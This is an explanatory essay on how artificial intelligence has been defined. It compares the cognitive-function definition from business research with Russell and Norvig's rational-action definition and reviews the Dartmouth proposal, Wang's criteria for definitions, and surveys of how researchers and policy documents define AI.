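# Definitions of Artificial Intelligence: Human Cognitive Functions and Rational Action

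## What the term names and what a definition of it must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) names both a field of research that formed in the 1950s and what the field tries to make, machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some do not mind, since many sciences defined their central concepts well only late in their development. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) partly accepts this argument but thinks the lack of an agreed definition causes problems. Researchers who mean different things by AI are unlikely to agree on how to build it or what would count as progress, and a single project can fail because its design decisions are based on different meanings.

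Two of the most used definitions of AI come from different disciplines. One, the cognitive-function definition, is common in business and management research. In *Next-Generation Digital Platforms*, an editorial for the information-systems journal *MIS Quarterly*, Rai, Constantinides and Sarker (2019) wrote that AI is typically defined as a machine's ability to "perform cognitive functions that we associate with human minds". Their examples include perceiving, learning, reasoning, making decisions, dealing with an environment and creativity. A cognitive function is a kind of mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, defined by what it achieves rather than how a brain or machine does it.

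The other comes from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open the fourth edition (2020) of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by describing the field's aim as understanding and building machines that can work out how to "act effectively and safely in a wide variety of novel situations" (as quoted in Alex's reading notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*). Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* clarifies "effectively" by defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The full rational-action definition is that intelligence consists in choosing actions that one can expect to achieve one's objectives, given what one has perceived. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. An objective is the standard for judging an agent's actions, and designers often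 write it as a number for the agent to maximize.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The term is older than either definition. In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College: John McCarthy, who taught mathematics there, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten people study "artificial intelligence" for two months in 1956.

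"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" does not define artificial intelligence. It starts from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". This conjecture needs no definition, because it covers any feature someone might name, but it does need examples. The proposal gives several, saying that the project would try to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. It then lists seven topics. Three are things that people do with their minds, namely using language, forming abstractions and thinking creatively. The other four are computers and the programs for them, networks of idealised neurons, a theory of how much calculation a problem takes, and self-improvement.

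Each of the four also attached a statement of what he meant to work on, and these statements, reproduced in Qin Longji's Chinese–English edition of the proposal (2019), contain early forms of both definitions. Rochester wanted a machine that would show originality. He saw two reasonable approaches, which were to find out how the brain produces originality and copy it, or to take a class of problems that require originality and look for a program that solves them. He had mostly tried the first. Minsky described a machine with input and output channels and a criterion of success or failure, which a trainer could teach by trial and error to show "goal-seeking" behaviour. Rochester's preferred approach takes the human mind as the model, while Minsky's test is whether the machine achieves its goal in its environment, which need not involve any comparison with humans.

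The proposal does not define the term, but readers may mistake a sentence from a later document for its definition. In *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (1956), a mailing list he drew up the year after the proposal, McCarthy explained that for present purposes the problem was to make a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Qin Longji's edition puts the list at the end of the proposal, so the mistake is easy to make. As a definition, the sentence relies entirely on the reader's existing sense of what is intelligent in a person, and McCarthy offered it only as a convenience.

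McCarthy meant the name to be bold. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon had wanted a modest title, with no hint of machine intelligence, for a collection of papers they were editing. Many of the papers submitted struck McCarthy as pedestrian, and when he had to name the summer project he decided to "nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the 1955 proposal for the workshop as the first use, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* (2023). Textbooks often date the phrase to 1956, the year of the workshop. The Language Log post notes that the proposers wrote the phrase without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new, and a reader's comment below it cites a 1951 science-fiction story about a robot with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human".

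Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to the workshop with a working program for proving theorems in logic, did not take to the name "artificial intelligence" and kept calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. McCarthy thought "artificial intelligence" won because people came to see the importance of stating the field's long-term goal in its name. But the name does not specify what would meet that goal, and part of the later argument over definitions is about this question.

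### A field, an ability and a kind of system

Another part of the argument arises because "AI" names three kinds of thing: a field that people study, an ability they attribute to machines, and a kind of system they buy or switch off.

Russell and Norvig treat AI as a field in the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where they define it as the study of agents, which "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". The cognitive-function definition treats AI as an ability. In their first chapter, Russell and Norvig shift to treating AI as a kind of system, sorting other people's definitions under headings such as "Systems that think like humans" and "Systems that act rationally". Rai and colleagues make a similar shift. They define AI as an ability but then discuss tasks in which AI replaces people, which only a system with that ability can do.

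Even authors who define the field may be answering different questions. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Rapaport, 2022) lists Nils Nilsson's 1971 statement that the goal of the work is to build machines for tasks that normally require human intelligence. It also lists Margaret Boden's 1977 definition of AI as the use of programs to understand the principles of intelligence, and human thought in particular. A program that diagnosed an illness correctly by a method no doctor could follow would clearly succeed by Nilsson's account, but it might be worth very little by Boden's unless somebody learned something about intelligence from it. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, treat these as complementary views of the field, one as an engineering discipline that creates intelligent machines and the other as an empirical science that models human intelligence by computation.

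Readers can mistake such differences for disagreement. A research project that fails completely still belongs to the field of AI, even though the machine it produced has none of the ability, so someone who objects that "this is not AI" may be right in one sense and wrong in another. But the three senses are easy to convert into one another. Given an account of the ability, an AI system is an artefact that has it, and the field is the study and construction of such artefacts. One can therefore compare the cognitive-function definition, which is about an ability, with the opening of Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, which is about the aim of a field. Both rest on some account of what intelligence is. Rapaport quotes Wang's remark that the "A" in "AI" is not a big issue and that the troubles come mostly from the "I".

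### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

A definition may report how people use a word or propose how they should use it. Wang calls the first a dictionary definition and the second a working definition. Surveys and statistics can establish a dictionary definition. Wang thinks the one for AI is fairly clear, namely whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a submission is in scope, but it would lead a research project into chaos because AI researchers have been doing so many different things. A project needs a working definition, which fixes what its members are trying to build. One researcher or team usually proposes it, and it may later become the common view.

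At the start of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which Language Log quotes, Alan Turing considered defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use. He rejected this approach because it would turn the question into one for an opinion poll, and instead proposed a test that a machine could pass or fail.

A dictionary definition is wrong if people don't use the word that way. A working definition may depart from usage on purpose, but it can still fail by being useless or by straying so far from usage that it describes a different subject. Rai and colleagues present the cognitive-function definition as typical, so it has the form of a dictionary definition, but anyone who relies on it to decide what to build or buy is treating it as a working definition. Russell and Norvig write "we define AI as", which explicitly introduces a working definition.

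A definition can be checked against usage by looking at its extension, the set of things it applies to. A definition is over-inclusive if its extension includes things that should be left out, and under-inclusive if it leaves out things that belong. The definition "a machine that does a task for which people need intelligence" covers every pocket calculator, because people need intelligence for long division, and most speakers would call that over-inclusive. The definition "a machine that can pass for a person in conversation" leaves out programs that only play chess, so it is under-inclusive for anyone who counts those programs as AI.

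What a definition covers can also change while its wording stays the same. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's 1991 textbook described AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, at the moment, better. Under this definition, a task stops being part of AI once a machine does it better than people. Rapaport makes the same observation about a 1971 suggestion that AI is a collective name for the problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer, since a problem is no longer AI once somebody solves it.

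### Four tests of a good definition

Wang judges working definitions of "intelligence" by four requirements taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1950 Carnap wanted to give probability theory a solid foundation and first had to fix what "probability" should mean. He required a good replacement for an everyday concept to be similar to that concept, exact, fruitful and simple.

Similarity means closeness to how people use the word. "Intelligence" was first used to describe people, so a definition that excludes an ordinary person no longer defines intelligence, whatever its other merits. People also talk sensibly about intelligence in animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials. Wang concludes that a definition must not depend on biological, historical or social traits peculiar to human beings, since that would make non-human intelligence impossible by definition. The definition also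 should not be as broad as possible, because most people do not consider a conventional program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, although it carries out something like mental work. It may ignore fringe uses, such as when advertisers call a product "intelligent" because it is more powerful than last year's model.

An exact definition draws a sharp boundary. Ideally it gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so that in any realistic case one can tell whether the concept applies or, if intelligence comes in degrees, how much of it there is. Wang therefore warns against defining intelligence by other vague words, such as "mind", "thinking" and "cognition". A definition in those terms is not wrong, but it draws no boundary until someone defines them too, which is no easier than defining intelligence. The cognitive-function definition has this problem because it relies on "cognitive functions"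 and "human minds". A formal definition is usually more exact, but people can still disagree about how to apply it. Mathematicians have fixed the axioms of probability completely, yet people still dispute what a probability is when they apply the axioms to the world. The rational-action definition is open to the same kind of dispute because somebody has to say what a given machine's objectives are.

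A definition is fruitful if it helps research. It should set a clear goal and guide design, above all by separating the features of human intelligence that a machine must reproduce from those that a builder can ignore. Wang also hopes that a good definition will make some old problems solvable and give AI a subject matter distinct from those of computer science and cognitive psychology. This requirement most clearly sets a working definition apart from a dictionary definition, which doesn't have to guide the design of a machine.

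Simplicity is the least controversial of the four, although people give different reasons for wanting it. Wang wants it because a simpler concept is easier to use. The processes behind intelligence can be complicated, as long as the definition picks out a few essential features from which many others follow.

A definition meets each requirement to some degree, and Wang uses the requirements to compare definitions rather than to pass or fail them. The requirements can conflict, as when the simpler of two definitions gives less guidance to someone building a system. Choosing a definition is then something like comparing weighted sums of scores, with each researcher setting the weights. Two researchers can therefore agree on how well the cognitive-function and rational-action definitions meet every requirement and still prefer different definitions. Wang's own definition treats intelligence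 as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources.

### Russell and Norvig's grid

The best-known classification of existing definitions is a grid with four cells. Russell and Norvig (2009), in the *Introduction* to their third edition, sort eight textbook definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they measure success against human performance or against an ideal, which they call rationality. A system is rational, in their sense, if it does the right thing given what it knows. The table below gives one of their examples for each cell, from books by John Haugeland (1985), Ray Kurzweil (1990), Patrick Winston (1992) and David Poole and colleagues (1998).

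| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Haugeland: "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" | Winston: the study of "the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act" |
| **Acting** | Kurzweil: "machines that perform functions that require intelligence when performed by people" | Poole and colleagues: "the study of the design of intelligent agents" |

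Each cell has its own method. To show that a program thinks as people do, one first needs a theory of how people think, drawn from introspection, psychological experiments or brain imaging. Newell and Simon wanted more than correct solutions from their General Problem Solver, so they compared its reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problems. To show that a program acts as people do, one only needs to examine its behavior. The standard example is the Turing test, which a computer passes if an interrogator who asks it written questions cannot tell whether the answers come from a person.

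The tradition of thinking rationally descends from Aristotle's logic, and by 1965 programs could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. Russell and Norvig see two obstacles to this approach. Much of what people know is informal and uncertain, which makes it hard to write in that notation, and a problem with only a few hundred facts can exhaust a computer's resources if it has no guidance on which steps to try first. Acting rationally means acting to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. Sound reasoning often helps with this, but some rational actions do not involve it, such as jerking a hand back from a hot stove, which works better than stopping to think.

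The rational-action definition belongs in this last cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Russell and Norvig as the chief proponents of defining AI in terms of acting rationally. They prefer this definition because rational action is more general than correct inference and its standard can be stated exactly in mathematics, whereas human behaviour is the sum of all the things people do. According to Alex, the fourth edition keeps both dimensions of the grid. The word "safely" in its opening sentence does not have a separate cell in the grid.

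Other definitions are harder to classify. Russell and Norvig quote Nilsson's 1998 textbook, in which AI concerns "intelligent behavior in artifacts", and put it under acting rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the same book defines AI as the attempt to build an artefact that can pass the Turing test, which would put it under acting humanly. Counting the definitions in each cell therefore requires judgement, and two careful readers can classify the same definition differently.

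The cognitive-function definition is even harder to place, because it closely resembles two definitions in Russell and Norvig's human column that they classify differently. Richard Bellman wrote in 1978 of automating "activities that we associate with human thinking", such as decision-making, problem solving and learning, which Russell and Norvig place under thinking. Kurzweil wrote of machines that perform functions, which they place under acting. Rai and colleagues' machine also performs functions, but theirs are functions that people associate with human minds, which is close to Bellman's wording. The evidence needed to show that a machine meets their definition depends on which part one stresses. If performing a function means delivering the right output, an observer can judge from behaviour alone. If the machine's own processing must be cognitive too, somebody has to examine how it reaches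 the output, as Newell and Simon did with their program.

Even the cognitive-function definition's place in the human column is open to doubt, because the definitions there measure a machine by how closely it matches people. In this definition, human minds serve only to identify the functions, and the wording does not specify how well, or in how human a manner, a machine has to perform them. A program that recognises faces far more reliably than any person, and makes none of the mistakes that people make, performs a function that people associate with human minds. It does badly if judged by fidelity to human performance, but well if judged against an ideal. Two of the functions that Rai and colleagues list, making decisions and interacting with an environment, are also what a rational agent does.

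## What surveys of definitions have found

Russell and Norvig sort eight definitions into their grid, all from textbooks. Other researchers have collected dozens of definitions from dictionaries, psychologists, government reports and academic journals, or have asked people in the field which ones they prefer. Their results give some idea of how widely people use the cognitive-function and rational-action definitions, though the results vary with the sources chosen and with who classifies the definitions.

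### Collections of definitions

Psychologists were comparing definitions of intelligence before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. According to an EBSCO reference article, most of the experts who offered a definition in 1921 equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities, while others emphasized the ability to adapt or learn. A wider survey by Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman in 1986 included a framework of 55 categories, or combinations of categories, for sorting the answers.

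*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is more recent and is the collection AI researchers know best. It contains 71 definitions that Legg and Hutter had come across over the years: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and joint statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions are of intelligence in general, and most were written with people in mind. Legg and Hutter thought that many of them express the same idea in different words, and they identified three recurring features: intelligence is a property that an agent has as it interacts with an environment, it concerns the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, which is close to the rational-action definition. It does not mention learning or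 understanding because they regard both as implied by the ability to succeed in many environments.

But the three features are spread unevenly over the collection. Nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, contain the word "goal", while none of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and joint statements does. Twelve of the latter group mention learning instead, usually in a list with abilities such as reasoning and understanding. Wikipedia's 2006 entry, for instance, called intelligence "a property of mind that encompasses many related mental abilities". The psychologists are divided. Anne Anastasi called intelligence a composite of several functions, whereas Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's society and culture. Someone who began with the dictionaries could reasonably have extracted a list of mental functions,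 which is close to the cognitive-function definition. Legg and Hutter's summary fairly reflects what they collected, but the emphasis on goals comes mostly from their own field.

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis collected definitions of intelligence and also surveyed professionals in several sectors. Wang credits them with identifying hundreds of definitions, and *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents preliminary results from their survey. In their invitation to possible respondents, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, they said they hoped to create "a unified message on the goal and definition of AI" and suggested that the field's lack of a coherent identity might be causing confusion. People who answer such an invitation probably care more about definitions than their colleagues do, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than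 of how many people hold each view.

The European Commission needed a definition so that its monitoring service, AI Watch, could find and count the companies and research groups that work on AI. Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) reviewed 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 for *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and three market reports. They judged most of the definitions vague because the definitions describe an ideal target rather than something a researcher could measure. They also identified four common features: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions (which includes reasoning and learning) and achieving specific goals. However, they cite only eight to 13 sources for each feature. Achieving goals has the fewest, although they call it the ultimate reason for AI systems.

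Samoili and colleagues started from a definition by a group of 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed, because it covers all four features. It is very close to the rational-action definition, describing systems that are given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret the data, reason about it and decide on the best action to reach the goal. Nobody can search a database of companies for software that decides on the best action, so Samoili and colleagues added a taxonomy of AI's subfields and a list of keywords, which they took from AI journals and company descriptions and then had experts review. The taxonomy's five core domains are reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. To apply a definition about goals, they had to use what is more or less a list of cognitive functions. A second edition in 2021, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial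 Intelligence 2.0*, added the legal definition from the Commission's proposed AI Act.

### What researchers work on and what they write

People may define a field one way and work in it another way. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) examined the work by sorting 996 publications cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook into the textbook's own grid. She assumed that a textbook cites what is important in its field. She put 987 of the publications, or 99%, in the two cells with an ideal standard. Only 27 were directly consistent with building machines that behave like humans, which she considered the most common expectation of AI. At least 18 publications must fit both descriptions, since the two figures total more than 996. Sweeney concluded that the gap between what people expect of AI research and what researchers do cripples the field's ability to measure its progress.

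The 99% figure is less decisive than it looks. The two authors who chose the publications are also the chief proponents of defining AI as acting rationally, and their bibliography may well favor that view. A different textbook might have changed the result. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sweeney found few references in common between textbooks published only a few years apart. In addition, Sweeney classified research, which is only indirect evidence of how the researchers would define AI. A paper on a faster search algorithm falls under an ideal standard because there is a best answer for the algorithm to find, but its author may still believe that intelligence is whatever human minds do.

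*Artificial intelligence in information systems research* (Collins, Dennehy and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field in which Rai and colleagues presented the cognitive-function definition as typical. Its search of nine journals and two conferences, for studies from 2005 to 2020 that were about AI or relied heavily on machine learning, returned 1,877 results. Two reviewers removed duplicates and irrelevant studies, narrowed the rest to 187 by title, keywords and abstract, and read those in full. They kept 98, although the paper reports 90 exclusions at this last step, which would leave 97.

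Of these 98 studies, 54 gave no clear definition of the AI they dealt with, and another seven gave a definition without citing a source. The other 37 cited a source for their definition, but nine of them defined something narrower than AI, either machine learning, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) or robots. Russell and Norvig's textbook was the most frequent source. Eight studies cited an edition of it, though several of them credited it with a definition about human cognitive abilities.

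Rai and colleagues' definition of AI was not typical among the 98 studies, though they described it that way. Two studies used it, and six more used similar wording about functions that people associate with humans or the human mind. Most of the studies (54) did not define AI at all. Eight is still a substantial group among the 44 that did, and the wording had little time to spread from Rai and colleagues' editorial, which appeared only in 2019.

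### Asking researchers and reading policy documents

Krafft and colleagues studied whether people who write about AI policy mean the same thing by AI as people who build it. In May and July 2019 they ran two surveys, mainly through AI mailing lists, and used answers from 98 researchers in one and 86 in the other. They also read 40 English-language policy and ethics documents published by governments, companies and non-profit organisations between 2017 and 2019. They applied Russell and Norvig's grid to both the survey answers and the documents so that they could compare the two.

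The first survey invited the researchers to write their own definition of AI, but only 18 did. Two of the study's authors sorted the definitions into the four cells and classed 13 of them (72%) as ideal. In a random sample of 18, this result would be compatible with anything from about half to nearly nine-tenths of all researchers, but these 18 had chosen both to take the survey and to write a definition. Working separately, the two coders put the same definition in the same cell only 56% of the time, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Disagreements about whether a definition concerned thinking or acting would not affect the 72%, but disagreements about whether its standard was human or ideal would.

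The second survey avoided some of these problems because the researchers surveyed made the choices themselves. Krafft and colleagues showed them four example definitions, one for each cell, and 65% chose one of the two ideal ones as the best. When asked directly which kind of definition mattered most, 66% chose an ideal kind. With 86 respondents, this is much better evidence that a majority leaned toward ideal definitions, at least among readers of AI mailing lists. About a third still preferred a human standard. The result also depends on how well the examples represented their cells. In a table of examples, Krafft and colleagues illustrate ideal thinking with Google's "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", which contains no obvious ideal, since people also learn and adapt.

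In the policy documents, by contrast, 57% of the definitions compared machines with human thought or behaviour. A committee of the British House of Commons, for example, described software that simulates "elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it, so the 57% majority depends on a handful of definitions from the other 25. Three coders sorted the definitions this time, and at least two of them agreed in 95% of cases, which is an easier standard to meet than agreement between coders working in a pair.

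Krafft and colleagues also searched all the definitions for the word "human", a check that did not depend on the coders' judgement. The word appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. The difference was in the expected direction, but the test is crude. For example, they recommend a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as one that fits researchers' views, and it describes systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The word search would count this as a comparison with humans, although the phrase only means that people set the goals.

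Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness would draw lawmakers' attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. They were writing before chatbots such as ChatGPT, when machines with broadly human-like abilities seemed more distant. But their worry was supported by their earlier research on surveillance in Seattle, where city employees did not consider automated licence plate readers or software that compares faces with police booking photos to be AI.

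Most researchers did. Participants in the first survey also saw six products and rated how much they agreed that each was based on AI. The table shows the share who agreed at least somewhat.

| Product | Researchers who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate reader | 80% |
| Booking photo comparison software | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
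| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Only the Roomba divided the researchers much. It senses its surroundings and acts on them, which makes it an agent, but most people would not call vacuuming a floor mental work. The binoculars and the infrared camera were easy to classify, so the list is not a demanding test. Even so, the researchers agreed more closely on which things count as AI than on how to define it, as people often do with everyday words. People rarely disagree about whether a chair is furniture, for example, even though few could define "furniture" well.

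People can also choose much the same criteria for intelligence and disagree about whether a system is intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Starting from Legg and Hutter's collection, they drew up ten criteria of intelligence, gave each a short explanation, and asked respondents which were relevant to how they used the word. Among the 303 who finished, 86% chose generalization, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. Field, occupation and career stage made no significant difference to most of the choices. But about 56% of students said the large language models of the time were intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers.

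One explanation is that they understood the same words differently. Højer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since "reasoning" is hard to define. Another is that criteria such as generalization come in degrees, and the students may have set a lower threshold. The verdicts concern systems from the end of 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would think of later ones.

The criteria do not clearly favour either definition. Reasoning is a standard example of a cognitive function. Generalization and adaptability, explained in the survey as handling new kinds of data, situations and tasks, are close to the "novel situations" in Russell and Norvig's fourth edition. But only 55% chose goal achievement, the core of the rational-action definition, which ranked eighth out of ten. The explanation beside it may have reduced its support, because accomplishing defined objectives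 and optimizing for specific tasks sounds more like a narrow tool than an intelligent agent.

Another 86 people began the survey but did not finish it, and many stopped just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues see this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by the word. They may be right, but people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

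### Does the field need one definition?

Even if a perfect survey found that 80% of researchers preferred the rational-action definition, a researcher would still have to decide whether to adopt it. Survey results bear directly on only one of the four requirements that Wang takes from Carnap, similarity to common usage. They do not show whether a definition is exact, fruitful or simple, and a vague definition may be popular because everyone can read their own view into it. Legg and Hutter, who favour a single definition, concede that it is hard to argue that any one is objectively correct.

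Some people think that AI has done well without an agreed definition. Krafft and colleagues credit Philip Agre, a computer scientist who became a critic of the field, with the remark that the lack of a precise and universally accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance". If the founders had defined AI as reasoning in formal logic, for example, people working on neural networks might have had to look for funding and journals elsewhere. Wang quotes a similar view from Randall Davis's presidential address to the main American association for AI, published in 1998. Davis wanted to treat intelligence as a collective noun, and AI as the study of "the design space of intelligences".

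The record since then gives this view some support. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the field reached extraordinary capabilities through experiment and competition on benchmarks while its central terms remained ambiguous. So a shared definition was not necessary for building powerful systems. It is harder to say whether its absence helped, because there is no comparable field of AI that started with a fixed definition.

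Wang complains that different definitions of intelligence cause problems when people discuss it, and gives the example of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. If intelligence is measured by the set of problems a system can solve, machines will probably overtake people, because machines can solve more problems every year while the set that people can solve stays roughly the same. If intelligence is instead a set of principles for making the best decisions one can from experience, a machine that follows these principles may be faster or more powerful than a person, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach, and people who understand the principles can still understand the machine. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about computers and still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible.

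Wang also argues that each definition is a view of the whole human mind, and that machines built to fit one view need not fit another. A perfect simulation of the brain, for instance, would not necessarily behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on having a human body and a human life. Wang compares the definitions to views of Mount Lu, which the Chinese poet Su Shi described as looking like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. He rejects both the idea that the definitions are different routes to the same goal and the idea that each describes only a part of intelligence, as in the parable of the blind men and the elephant. He considers the various kinds of AI to be different fields that share a name for historical reasons.

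This goes further than his evidence supports. Confusion between definitions is a good reason for each project to state its working definition, which Wang argues every project has whether or not its members admit it, but it is not a reason for the whole field to choose the same one. Agre's remark and most of Wang's complaint can both be right, since a field can benefit from allowing many aims while a single team suffers from not knowing its own. They do conflict over what researchers in different projects owe one another. In his own presidential address to the same association as Davis, published in 2006, Ronald Brachman worried that the field was breaking into pieces, and thought that real artificial intelligence would require combining them. If he was right, the people who build the pieces need some common idea of the whole.

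Højer and colleagues' survey suggests that this common idea may be closer than researchers assume. More than 80% of respondents chose each of the three leading criteria, yet only about 45% thought that more of their colleagues would agree than disagree with their notion of intelligence, and another 35% were unsure. Some of the disagreement Wang describes may therefore be more expected than real. But agreeing on three broad criteria falls well short of agreeing on a definition, as the split between students and senior researchers showed.

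Researchers continue to propose definitions. Stone (2020), replying to Wang in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, called his article thoughtful but wanted a broader definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, starts from the same four requirements as Wang and aims for a definition that would allow a fair comparison of people and machines. Chen thinks existing definitions are too centred on humans to allow this.

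Nguyen doubts that anyone will find a universal definition, however much the existing ones have in common. He offers a list of features instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- learning and problem-solving
- adaptability and the acquisition of skills
- goal achievement, planning and prediction
- knowledge and understanding
- reasoning and abstraction
- efficiency when resources are limited

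Nguyen uses the list to explain why experts have disagreed so sharply about language models. In 2023 a team of researchers described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that current systems were not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks the team was impressed by the breadth of what GPT-4 could do, while LeCun cared about planning, reasoning and an understanding of the world. If English had a separate word for each of these, the two sides could see immediately how much of their dispute was about machines and how much was about the word "intelligence".

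The list includes both cognitive functions and the achievement of goals, so using it does not require choosing between the two definitions. This breadth makes it less exact. Nguyen does not say how much of each feature a system needs, or whether a lot of one can make up for a lack of another. This may not matter to researchers comparing two models, because they can compare them feature by feature. But a city official cannot use the list to decide whether a rule about AI covers a licence plate reader until somebody sets a threshold.

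## AI as the performance of human-associated cognitive functions

The cognitive-function definition also lacks a threshold. Rai and colleagues name seven functions but do not specify how many a machine needs. They call this definition the typical one but cite no source for it.

### Where the wording comes from

Management consultants were already using almost the same sentence when the editorial came out in March 2019. McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), a report on a business survey from November 2018, gives the typical definition of AI as a machine's ability to "perform cognitive functions associated with human minds". Its examples are perception, reasoning, learning and the solving of problems. *An executive's guide to AI*, the firm's interactive page for managers, is even closer to the editorial's wording. It also uses the phrase "we associate", and it lists the same functions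 in the same order, except that Rai and colleagues add decision-making and end with "demonstrating creativity" instead of "exercising creativity".

McKinsey's newsletter *At #1* (2019) ranked the guide as the firm's most popular AI article of 2018, so it was out by then. But the interactive version is undated, and McKinsey elsewhere lists the guide under 17 November 2020, so its wording may have changed in between. The dates show only that McKinsey had printed the shorter form four months before the editorial appeared. Rai and colleagues may have taken their sentence from the guide, or both texts may have drawn on a source that neither names.

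In November 2016, Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence had a similar sentence, which said that people colloquially use the term when a machine mimics "cognitive" functions that "humans associate with other human minds". The article distinguished this usage from that of computer science, where it described the ideal intelligent machine as a rational agent. A footnote to the colloquial sentence cited page 2 of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. By March 2022, Wikipedia's editors had attributed the definition to "some popular accounts" and added that major AI researchers reject it, citing the same page. The book can support both claims because its grid collects definitions that Russell and Norvig do not adopt. However, the note supporting the claim of rejection names only Russell and Norvig, so "major AI researchers" suggests wider agreement than the note shows.

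Information-systems researchers have cited the book less carefully. In the review by Collins and colleagues, eight studies took a definition from Russell and Norvig, but none took the one that Russell and Norvig defend. One study credited the 1995 edition with Bellman's phrase about activities that people associate with human thinking, which Russell and Norvig only quote. Three credited them with a sentence about machines that exhibit human intelligence. The other four credited them with systems that "mimic cognitive functions", which is closer to Wikipedia's sentence than to anything in the grid. Those four may have taken both the sentence and its footnote from Wikipedia, but the review does not trace their source. Anyone who relied on these eight studies would wrongly believe that the standard textbook defines AI by human cognition.

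The idea is older than any of these texts. Rapaport quotes James Slagle, who wrote in 1971 of behaviour that "we call intelligent behavior when we observe it in human beings". In a 1990 dictionary of cognitive psychology, Michael Eysenck defined AI as the attempt to develop complex programs "capable of performing difficult cognitive tasks". Both halves of the later definition had been in print for decades, so several people could have combined them independently.

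McKinsey has since dropped the word "typically". In a web explainer published in April 2023 and updated a year later, it defines AI as this ability rather than describing how people use the term.

### What each part of the definition means

If AI is an ability, a machine can have it while switched off, just as a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Abilities also come in degrees. Someone who makes one basketball shot in ten has some ability to shoot, and the definition does not specify how often a machine must succeed to have the ability.

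It is not always clear whether an ability belongs to a machine alone or to a larger system. Rai and colleagues discuss people and AI working as an integrated unit, such as a surgeon operating with a robot, where the performance belongs to neither alone. Similarly, a language model that looks up facts with a search engine may answer a question it could not answer by itself. Whether "the machine" remembers the fact then depends on whether the search engine counts as part of it.

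"Perform" is a stronger word than Wikipedia's "mimics" because it means that the machine at least completes the task. A machine that performs a multiplication has multiplied, whereas an actor who mimics a surgeon does not operate on anyone. People disagree about whether outward performance is enough for functions such as understanding.

The word "cognitive" excludes emotions and desires, which people also associate with human minds, but it excludes little else. Rai and colleagues' list of cognitive functions includes interacting with the environment, which even a thermostat does. The functions also overlap, since making a decision often involves reasoning and solving a problem. The list follows the words "such as", so it is open-ended, and nobody has given a rule for adding to it.

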